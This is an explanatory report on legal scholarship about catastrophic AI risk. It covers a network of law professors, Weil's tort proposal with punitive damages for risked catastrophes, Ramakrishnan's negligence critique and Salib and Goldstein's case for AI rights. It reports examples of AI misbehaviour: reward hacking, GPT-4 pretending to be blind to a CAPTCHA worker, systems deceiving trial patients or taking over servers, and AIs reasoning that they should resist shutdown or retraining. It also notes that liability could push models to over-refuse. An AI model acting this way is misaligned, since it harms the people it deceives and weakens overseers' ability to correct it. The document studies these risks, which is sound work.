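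The money never came. Around the turn of 2024, Rachel Weinberg of Manifund told Salib that an unexpected rush of year-end grants had used up the regrantors' shared funds. She apologized for raising false expectations.

No law review appears to have held a symposium on AI safety since. A symposium would have been better evidence of acceptance than a single article, because the editors would have had to commit to the theme, not just to one manuscript they liked. The lack of one is weaker evidence against acceptance, because the three professors may never have proposed one to a review after the funding fell through.

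The closest substitute was *AI on Trial*, a conference on liability for AI that Lawfare and Georgetown University's law school organized. It had one panel on how tort and intellectual property law already apply to AI, another on regulation and free speech, and a conversation with an official from the Justice Department's antitrust division. Alan Rozenshtein, a third author of the summit agenda, presented the free speech discussion on the Lawfare podcast. But the conference was about liability in general, and it could not confer the prestige of a law review.

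### Retreats, a paper series and a lunch at Harvard

CLAIR's own events have been smaller. Its writers' retreat in February 2026 came with a $1,000 honorarium. For a salaried professor, that is more a reason to set aside a few days for a draft than an income. LawAI's fellowships, by contrast, have to support people for a whole summer.

Arbel also built and leads an initiative on law and AI at the University of Alabama. The law school's *AI Legal Studies* page describes AI safety as the initiative's focus. "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", which Arbel wrote with Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, carries the label "AI Safety Legal Paper Series". The school also uses this kind of label for work that isn't about catastrophes, listing a student's paper on AI in the art world as an "AI Legal Safety Research Paper". Alabama also hosted a first "Roundtable on the Law of AI Safety", where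 Kolt presented his work on AI agents. The network could have a paper series and a conference without a large donor because it had a university's name and some of a professor's time.

On 22 September 2025 Arbel and Salib returned to Harvard Law School, where both had spent time earlier in their careers, to give students a lunch talk. According to the school's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), they planned to introduce catastrophic risks from AI, explain the debate over how likely and how near those risks are, and take questions, including about careers. The Harvard Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy Association, a student group, lists the talk. In February 2026 the students' programme at the school included a talk by Gabriel Weil on tort law and catastrophic AI risk.

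Some of the students at these talks may soon choose articles for a law review, though there is no evidence that the talks influenced any selection. Harvard professors outside CLAIR's circle also took an interest. In autumn 2025, Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith, two of the law school's best-known professors, taught a course on the law of AI emergencies in national security. The Berkman Klein Center's *We don't know what the risks are* (2026) connects the course with the "runaway threat" from AI.

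The network has no common policy. Frazier is now at the University of Texas and was once a senior research fellow at LawAI, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. In July 2025 he published "The Perils of Premature AI Regulation and the Case for an AI Moratorium", listed on National Law Review's *Kevin Frazier* page. That year LawAI's staff were raising legal problems with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Law professors can disagree in this way because they don't speak for an organization. This makes the network harder to dismiss as a lobby but less able to push for a particular law.

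### Among other scholars of AI law

The network's members also attend meetings that AI-safety groups do not run. One is the Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence, which Matthew Sag and Charlotte Tschider founded in March 2022. It first met online because of the pandemic, and Emory University's law school in Atlanta has hosted it every year since. Emory Law (2025) lists the law school and a university-wide AI initiative as supporters.

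Emory Law's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence 2026 Call for Papers* invited work on any legal question about AI, asked for nearly complete drafts, and promised a competitive selection for a limited number of places. Attendees must read all the papers beforehand. Presenters face specialists in AI law, including many who do not share CLAIR's concerns, and so get something closer to peer review than a law review's student editors provide.

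Emory Law's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 58 past participants, including Salib, Frazier, Arbel, Weil and Sharma. In March 2026 the list had 46 names and included Salib and Frazier but not the other three, who probably attended for the first time that April.

None of these five has won any of the roundtable's five best-paper awards. The winning papers were about human supervision of automated decisions, self-driving cars, the digital afterlives of dead people, federalism, and AI agents. The paper on AI agents, Christina Lee's "AI Agents' Shadow Principals", won in 2026 and covers a subject close to Kolt's. Scholars in the wider field are evidently interested in AI agents, whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

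Salib regrets the distance between people who study existential risk and people who study bias or privacy. He suspects that many who study bias or privacy watched social media companies promise liberation but deliver surveillance, and now distrust any claim from the industry about what its technology will do. He thinks the two groups' concerns overlap technically and legally.

### The articles

Arbel has posted an eight-item reading list on AI safety law on LessWrong, under the name yonathan_arbel, and apologized for including his own work. Salib or Arbel wrote or co-wrote five of the items, and people with ties to LawAI wrote the other three, which suggests that the literature at that point came almost entirely from one small circle.

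The table includes the seven papers on the list, but not the summit agenda. It also includes Kolt's later article on AI agents and, for comparison, a paper by Arbel and David Hoffman on using AI to interpret legal texts. At least one author of each paper has held the affiliation shown, though not always at the time of writing. Weil, for example, joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in January 2025, according to the group's *Gabriel Weil*.

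| Article | Journal and year | Tie to AI-safety bodies | Risk premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib, "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" | Washington University Law Review, 2024 | Center for AI Safety, CLAIR | AI could soon make pandemic viruses or attack infrastructure; misaligned agents could cause catastrophe on their own |
| Kolt, "Algorithmic Black Swans" | Washington University Law Review, 2024 | LawAI | Rare but catastrophic events, which regulators must anticipate |
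| Arbel, Tokson and Lin, "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" | Arizona State Law Journal, 2024 | CLAIR | Dangers of AI systems that rules for single uses would miss |
| Arbel and Hoffman, "Generative Interpretation" | New York University Law Review, 2024 | CLAIR | No catastrophic premise |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, "Law-Following AI" | Fordham Law Review, 2025 | LawAI | AI agents may obey illegal orders or choose illegal means |
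| Salib and Goldstein, "AI Rights for Human Safety" | Virginia Law Review, 2026 | CLAIR, Center for AI Safety | AGI whose goals differ from ours may come into violent conflict with humans |
| Kolt, "Governing AI Agents" | Notre Dame Law Review, 2026 | LawAI | Agents act instead of only producing text, so their failures do more damage and can spread |
| Weil, "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" | Draft on SSRN, 2024 | LawAI, Center for AI Policy | Catastrophes that the law must deter before they happen |
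| Eyal and Arbel, "Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future" | Draft on SSRN | CLAIR | Developers' incentives do not match public safety |

The table shows that student editors at several well-regarded law reviews were willing to publish articles that start from severe risks. It doesn't show how many other reviews rejected these articles, or how many similar manuscripts were never published. It also can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the authors' reputations. Salib had already published in the law reviews of Chicago, Northwestern and Texas, and Arbel was able to place an article unrelated to catastrophe at New York University. Editors who use an author's record as a shortcut would have looked at both men's work whatever its topic.

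The table also doesn't measure influence, which would require evidence that people outside the circle used the articles. Those inside it plainly read one another. Salib thanks Arbel, Frazier and Winter in the first footnote of *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Kolt thanks Salib and Tokson in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) and cites Arbel's article with Tokson and Lin. Both also presented their drafts more widely, Salib at a Yale conference on free expression and Kolt at a forum for junior scholars run by Chicago and ETH Zurich.

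An editor could also accept one of these articles without believing its premise. Salib begins with the danger that AI will help people build biological weapons, and argues that effective safety laws will have to limit what AI systems may output. If the First Amendment protects those outputs as speech, courts will apply their strictest tests and may strike down the best laws. Salib therefore considers each possible speaker. He argues that the developer isn't the speaker, because its system can say almost anything and the developer can't predict what it will say. The user isn't either, because people ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The AI system has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, none of whom is speaking.

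He argues that courts should still review government censorship of AI, but less strictly. People have a protected interest in listening, even to a speaker without rights, and they use AI as a tool for their own speech. Whether he is right does not depend on whether AI ever causes a catastrophe.

Other scholars have taken Salib's argument seriously without settling it. Volokh (2024) maintains in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, with the usual exceptions, such as defamation. Another article in Lawfare treats Salib's argument as a leading version of the view that AI output is not speech. This recognition is not independent, since Salib, Frazier and Rozenshtein have all been editors at Lawfare.

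Kolt makes more modest claims. He cites studies in which AI agents hacked websites by themselves, and calls some other dangers, such as agents that copy themselves and acquire money, "more speculative". He mainly argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with AI agents. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, monitor their work or sue them afterwards, but an AI agent may make decisions that nobody can interpret, faster than anyone can follow. He proposes designing agents to serve society's interests as well as the user's, making their activities visible to outsiders, and settling who is liable for the harm they cause.

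The most detailed response from outside the network came from Eliza Mik, who reviewed the draft in November 2025 for Jotwell, a site where law professors write about recent work they like. She called it a must-read and praised Kolt for testing old legal frameworks before inventing new ones, but she rejected his claim that AI agents are actors and not tools. She considers them software, and says software has always failed to do what its users meant. In her view, what Kolt calls disloyalty might be a badly defined objective or a sloppy instruction, and the hard problem is still how to divide liability among the many people who built and used the program. She also asked at what point a tool becomes an actor, which Kolt had left largely unexplained. More capable agents will not settle that question by themselves, because Mik's objection is about who should be responsible for a machine's decisions,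 however good those decisions become.

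## Gabriel Weil's proposal to use tort law against catastrophic risk

Who should pay for a machine's decisions is a question of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro University's law school, thinks companies that build or deploy advanced AI should pay for the harm their systems do, and also for catastrophes that they risked but that never happened.

### From carbon taxes to AI

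Weil came to Touro in 2022 as an environmental lawyer. He had worked on climate policy at the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil* page. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, he said he had been loosely connected with effective altruism for a long time and had known about AI risk for more than a decade. He had thought of it as a technical problem with no obvious role for a lawyer.

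He changed his mind around the summer of 2023, which he spent on a fellowship called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). The programme brings people from the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities into AI safety and gives each a mentor. Weil was the only lawyer among about 15 to 20 fellows. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Montreal institute Mila, taught him the technical side. The fellows spent the second half of the summer working together in Prague.

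Gabriel Weil recalls in Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* that non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI but were "totally failing to engage with existing tort law doctrine". The economist Robin Hanson, for example, had proposed extra damages for accidents that resembled the start of an AI takeover. Weil spent about six months writing an 80-page article on what the doctrine would allow. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work, gave him a grant for a research assistant and travel, and Vox wrote about the article. He now sits on the board of PIBBSS.

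Weil usually favored taxing externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction, but he told Filan that he chose lawsuits for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can easily tax it, but someone hurt by a flood would have to sue emitters all over the world. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to sue over, because a victim can often identify the system that caused the injury. He expects them to be harder to tax, because two systems of the same size may carry very different risks, and a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

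### Negligence and strict liability

Under existing law, the victim of an AI accident would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts judge reasonable care narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil says, a court would not ask whether a company should have built an AI system at all. The victim would have to name a precaution that the company should have taken, and often nobody knows of one that would have worked. The victim would have the best chance of winning against a company that had skipped a precaution its competitors routinely took.

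Victims can also sue over defective products. Weil expects most AI cases of this kind to concern the system's design. Courts would then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so the victim would again have to show how to build a safe system, even though lawyers often describe product liability as strict. Product liability also requires a commercial sale, so it would not cover a system that a company used only for itself.

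Under true strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and a builder who blasts with dynamite. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wants courts to include training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals. When one company builds such a system, another adapts it and a third deploys it, each could be liable if its own part was abnormally dangerous. In most states, the victim could then collect full damages from any liable company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves.

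Most successful plaintiffs receive compensatory damages, which aim to make up for what they lost. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil prefers the economic justification for punitive damages, that they deter harmful conduct when compensatory damages alone would be too low to do so.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability would make companies pay for ordinary accidents, but Weil argues that it can't make them pay for the worst outcomes, since nobody could sue after human extinction. A disaster might also destroy the courts, or kill so many people that the company went bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. He calls such harms "practically non-compensable". He told Filan that current liability insurance seems to stop at about $10 billion, though in the paper he assumed that insurers might eventually cover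 up to $1 trillion.

A company that paid every claim against it would therefore still have reason to take catastrophic risks. Weil imagines a project with a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company would have good reason to pursue the project even though it would be a bad bet for everyone else.

His solution is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident reveals it. In his main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system was aligned when it deployed it, but it could not have been sure that any misalignment would do such limited harm. Weil would therefore make it pay for the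 patients' losses and also the expected cost of the catastrophe it had risked, which is the harm multiplied by its probability.

He divides that cost among the victims with a formula, which he explains in a post on the EA Forum, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
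|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages | $8 billion |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $1 million |
| CT | Total expected harm for which victims could collect damages | $200 million |
| EP | Elasticity: how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk | 0.6 |
| EA | The average elasticity for all the injuries counted in CT | 0.4 |
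| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $60 million |

The $8 billion is the expected cost of a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people, valuing each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The plaintiff suffered one two-hundredth of the compensable harm, so their share starts at $40 million.

The elasticities then adjust this share. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. The deceived patient's injury has an elasticity of 0.6, one and a half times the average, so the award rises to $60 million. If an ordinary dosing error by the system caused another patient an equally costly injury with an elasticity of 0.04, the punitive award would be $4 million.

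Weil designed the formula to discourage superficial repairs. A company might train its system to stop lying to patients without making it any less likely to do something far worse. The company would pay less compensation, but N would stay the same, so the remaining victims would share the same total in punitive damages. A company that reduced N would save money even if small accidents stayed just as common.

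Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he suggests that a jury could estimate it by adding up the harm the system actually did. The two differ if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring anyone. If the jury divides by the actual $200 million, the company pays $8 billion in one case out of ten, so when it decides to deploy the system it expects to pay only a tenth of N. For the company to expect to pay all of N, the jury would have to divide by $20 million, the harm expected beforehand, and award the deceived patient $600 million. Weil's shortcut therefore works only if a dangerous system is almost certain to cause a smaller accident.

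### Estimating the risk

A court needs a figure for N to use the formula. Weil suggests that specialists test the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, because the testers will not have thought of every route. The estimate has to reflect what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. An accident can therefore suggest which routes to test, but a jury should not treat a risk as larger merely because something later went wrong.

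Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials, and points out that juries already put a dollar value on pain. He doesn't think juries need to be accurate, because a company deciding whether to deploy a system looks at the average award it can expect, so random errors in both directions would have little effect on its decision.

The errors may not be random, though. If one expert put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion, the resulting awards would differ by a factor of a million. Juries can compare a claim for pain with thousands of earlier injuries, but there are no earlier extinctions to show whether experts usually guess too high or too low.

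In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil answers that every programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk. He told Filan that regulators have the harder task, since they need to know both how large the danger is and what companies should do about it. This is a good argument against relying on detailed safety rules, but a weaker one against modest rules. A regulator can require a cheap test after concluding only that the risk is probably large enough to justify it, while a jury using Weil's formula has to convert its estimate of the risk into a dollar amount.

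Hanson had tried to avoid the problem with a checklist of features that an accident might share with an AI takeover. A fixed formula would raise the damages for each feature present. Weil finds it arbitrary to weight the features equally and doubts that each is a yes-or-no question. He would still welcome a simpler formula than his own if researchers could find one that tracked the risk well.

The awards could also exceed what any company could pay. At $10 million a life, a one-in-eight-million chance of killing everyone has an expected cost of $10 billion, the limit Weil gives for current insurance. Even his $1 trillion limit corresponds to a chance of only one in 80,000. Weil acknowledges that a system with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would produce an award too large to collect, but on these figures the problem starts at much lower risks. A rich company could pay part of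 the award from its own assets, and the threat of bankruptcy would still deter it. But once the award exceeded those assets, the company would pay no more for taking a larger risk.

### Systems that give no warning

Weil told Filan that his scheme also needs a dangerous system to have a high probability of causing a smaller accident before a large one, though not a long series of them. Besides the clinical trial, his example of a smaller accident is a system that defrauds people online to gather resources and takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. If a legislature announced the rule in advance, there might never be a lawsuit, because companies would try hard to avoid the accidents that triggered it.

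A more capable system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. In the comments on his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil accepted that his framework "wouldn't work very well" in a world where decision-makers expected few warning accidents. He also saw that companies might learn to prevent these accidents without preventing the catastrophe. Under his formula, they would then avoid punitive damages because there would be no injured plaintiffs.

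Weil would therefore require companies to buy insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more coverage for more dangerous abilities. An executive who thinks the risk is imaginary would then have to convince an insurer of that. His example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction. But an insurer will never receive a claim for human extinction either. It would take that risk into account only if it expected courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents, so insurance can't replace the missing warnings.

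### The legal obstacles

Tort law generally limits liability to foreseeable harms. Weil gives the example of a driver who cuts off another car and delays it by 30 seconds. If a third driver hits the delayed car two miles later, the first driver is not liable because the crash was not foreseeable. An AI company could likewise argue that nobody foresaw a system coercing patients. Weil replies that courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and AI executives talk publicly about misaligned systems. But he admits that the doctrine is "pretty mushy", and judges could easily disagree about how broadly to define the type of harm.

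The requirement of malice or recklessness is a much bigger obstacle. A plaintiff who can hardly prove that an AI company was careless will find it even harder to prove that it was reckless. Weil thinks the requirement makes little economic sense. In the 1990s A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes a lawsuit, and a company can escape a lawsuit whether or not it was reckless. Courts did not adopt their argument, and Weil told Filan not to expect them to follow his, since Polinsky and Shavell are "much more prestigious people than I am".

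Weil also sees problems with relying on courts. Judges have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred, and they could not easily drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone. The US Supreme Court also limits punitive damages on due process grounds, partly so that defendants have fair notice of what they may have to pay. Weil therefore looks mainly to state legislatures. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement and would give companies notice, which might satisfy the Court.

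Weil acknowledges that legislatures rarely make it easier to sue. What lawmakers call tort reform nearly always limits liability. He hopes that a future alarm about AI will make damages seem moderate compared with a ban, and, like Salib, he wants a finished proposal to be available by then. In June 2025 he argued against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which could have prevented states from adopting his proposal. Frazier of CLAIR had supported the moratorium, partly because differing state liability rules might stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that it would replace emerging forms of accountability with a vacuum.

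When someone is killed, their estate can sue for what they suffered before dying, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, though, nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who lost it. If a court applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, since no relatives would remain to suffer a loss. N would then leave out the outcome Weil most wants to deter. He doubts that a judge who had accepted the rest of his argument would be so literal, but he would like legislatures to add the value of the victim's life to wrongful death claims.

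Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, favours contract over tort law. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he describes how developers sell software "as-is" and disclaim liability in terms that users must accept. Courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical goods in the mid-twentieth century, but software disclaimers have survived. Ball recognizes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate them. Contract could work well where a business buys an AI service and bargains over who pays for its mistakes. Weil's argument starts with victims who neither made nor bought the system. A person who dies in an AI-assisted pandemic has not agreed to any terms of service, so a contract can't settle what the developer owes.

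One critic on the EA Forum doubted that courts would ever apply strict liability to advanced AI, writing that "even Gabriel Weil accepts" that training and deploying it is very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil replied that this was not his view. He quoted his paper's statement that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power. He wrote that the open question was whether training them creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when companies take reasonable care.

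The critic misread Weil's view of the definition but made a similar prediction about judges. Weil told AXRP that advanced AI plausibly meets the test for abnormally dangerous activities, but that courts are currently unlikely to apply that label to any kind of software development. His proposal therefore depends on first persuading courts to accept a premise about AI risk that many law professors found strange.

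### A new title

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024), a draft dated 13 January 2024, combined the changes described above with a few smaller ideas, such as paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. In a summary posted soon afterwards, Weil reported that most objections came from people who doubted the catastrophic risk or the politics, and that few accepted the risk but still rejected the legal argument.

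The paper has since been retitled. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, cites it as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence", forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. The citation leads to the same SSRN entry that Weil had given for the original draft. The main elements of the proposal were still in place in 2026. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk that February in which Weil would present strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

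The Oregon Law Review will print the article about three years after the draft appeared. Weil was promoting the idea before a journal had accepted the article. When he spoke to Filan, he was already discussing possible bills with state legislators, and he said many of them were afraid to offend the technology lobby.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, published his article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. While Weil starts with a catastrophe and looks for legal tools that could prevent it, Ramakrishnan asks which existing tort rule suits foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's leading AI products. He prefers negligence, with some changes.

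The proposal's most detailed legal critic is familiar with AI safety and shares much of Weil's concern. He counts biological catastrophe among the most important risks of advanced AI, and he thanks Weil, Salib, O'Keefe and Hendrycks for their comments, along with well-known figures in the field such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of strict liability would penalize developers of useful products. If an AI tutor taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a digital wallet and steal the money, the tutor's developer would have to pay. A developer would also have to pay for every reasonable but mistaken medical diagnosis that led to a death. Developers can't charge for many of the benefits that society receives from their models, so if they had to bear all the costs, they would make the models refuse too many requests or keep them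 out of medicine altogether.

Weil answers that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy might keep a company in business, but the company would still save money by making its model refuse any question that could lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, the government would need a separate subsidy for each useful ability in each situation, which he considers impractical.

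These examples count against strict liability for all AI harm, whereas Weil would confine it to abnormally dangerous systems. Ramakrishnan recognizes the difference and names Weil as one of the few supporters of strict liability who have addressed misuse. He still objects to the narrower rule, noting that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, because the danger lies in how buyers use them. He also finds it hard to say where abnormal danger begins. Even if a system that can attack a power grid qualifies, a court must still decide whether one that can find flaws in complicated software does, when defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

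The comparison with guns fits a case where a user orders an AI system to attack someone. It fits the clinical trial less well, because nobody misused the system there and the danger came from the system's own behaviour. Ramakrishnan's point about common activities is harder for Weil to answer. Under the test Weil applies, courts can't treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is common. Weil relied on the enormous cost of computing to show that frontier training is uncommon, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers soon. A legislature could ignore the test, but a court that followed it might have to stop applying strict liability just as the danger became widespread.

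Ramakrishnan also wants to change negligence law. A developer would probably owe nothing now if its AI sales agent defrauded a customer, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. He would extend the developer's duty of care to cases where a model does something that closely resembles a serious human wrong. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a teenager to commit suicide, without evidence of what the developer did wrong.

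The malfunction rule would remove much of the difficulty that led Weil to strict liability, because the patients in his clinical trial example could point to the system's deception and would not have to identify the precaution the company missed. The rule would not replace his punitive damages, since compensation for the patients would not reflect the larger disaster the company risked.

Other tort scholars also favour a mixture of rules. In *Untangling AI Liability*, forthcoming in the California Law Review, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose different approaches for different AI harms and examine how much insurance would be available. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, they would apply negligence to some harms and product liability, strict liability or no liability to others.

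Ramakrishnan worries most that any kind of tort liability, including his own version, gives AI companies that fear lawsuits a reason not to look for their systems' risks or publish what they find. Society depends on these companies to discover those risks. Weil's formula could make this worse, because if a company's own tests suggested a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the plaintiff's lawyers would use them to prove N. Weil would also hold the company responsible for what it should have known, which limits the advantage of ignorance, but outsiders would find it hard to prove what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

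For this reason Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check that companies investigate and reduce their risks. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had already written that tort law should play a subsidiary role, and that they would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that companies impose risks on others without paying for them. He told Filan that some safety rules could also help, provided that any statute creating them expressly preserved the right to sue.

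## Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights as a safety measure

Weil and Ramakrishnan both want courts to make companies pay for harm their AI systems do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein look further ahead, to AGI systems that act without human supervision. They argue that rules designed to hold people accountable will fail once such systems exist, so the law will have to deal with the systems directly. They would start by giving the systems private law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. They argue that a misaligned system with these rights would usually gain more by trading with people than by attacking them.

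### Which systems the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein think an AI system could start a serious conflict with humanity only if its goals conflict with ours, it can reason strategically, and it has at least moderate power.

Goals can conflict without malice. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course of a video-game boat race. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and ignored the race. Another AI learned to collect apples while monsters attacked it, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Even an AI with the right final goal might resist its owner's attempt to switch it off, because it couldn't pursue that goal afterward. Two groups with opposing aims could also each build an obedient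 AI, and the two AIs would conflict even though neither was misaligned.

Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. A misaligned system without this ability would not foresee that its owner might shut it down, so shutting it down would be easy. Salib and Goldstein find early signs of this ability in existing systems. During safety testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

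Giving AI systems rights would make little difference to safety if the systems were very weak or very strong. People can always control a weak system, and a strong enough one could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein focus on the wide range between these extremes, which they place around human ability "with large error bars in both directions". They counted the AI systems of early 2026 as weak in this sense, but noted that in April Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too good at breaking into computers to release publicly.

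### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would profit by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The original system would then achieve none of its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will side with its owner. The system therefore has to plan for opposition from everyone who might help the company, and the company puts all these people in danger without paying for it.

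Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack does the same to humans. Each side would try to make its attack final, because a surviving enemy could strike back. The table shows how well each side does, in arbitrary units.

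| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and humans face the same choice. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

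The numbers assume that a victor takes the resources the loser would have used, that war destroys some of those resources, and that it is better to attack than to defend. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, but the order is open to dispute. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other, and the problem would be fear rather than greed. Salib and Goldstein recognize that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because people often use it to model conflict and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but it is not evidence that humans and AIs would face these payoffs.

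### Why punishment or a ban on shutdown would fail

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law cannot deter AI systems from hurting people by threatening punishment, because a system in this game already expects humans to destroy it if they can. Similarly, if a state executed people for theft, a thief would risk no further punishment by committing murder. O'Keefe's proposal to give AI agents duties without rights avoids this objection because it relies on training agents to obey the law rather than threatening them.

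A right not to be shut down looks more promising, since fear of shutdown drives much of the conflict. The owner could not delete the system but could still make it work almost all the time on the owner's projects. In the model, this right raises the payoff for AIs that obey an exploitative owner from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the human payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The other payoffs stay the same. AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000.

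This peace would keep humans safe only while they exploited the AIs. If people grew kinder and stopped, the AIs could again gain 5,000 by attacking.

It also fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. The two sides still face a prisoner's dilemma, but to keep the peace, the new right would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000, and 3,999 is not enough for both.

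Even if such a deal were mathematically possible, the AIs might not believe that it would last. Humans would give something up with each protection they granted, so they would always be tempted to revoke it. The temptation would be especially strong if AIs were becoming more powerful, because humans could defeat them more easily now than later. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens.

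### How trade changes the game

Contracts solve a smaller version of the same dilemma. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 6 for something worth 1 to the seller, and they agree on a price of 3. If no court will enforce the deal, the buyer can take the goods and keep the money, or the seller can take the money and keep the goods. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court will make whoever cheats pay damages, each does better by keeping the bargain, so they can trade.

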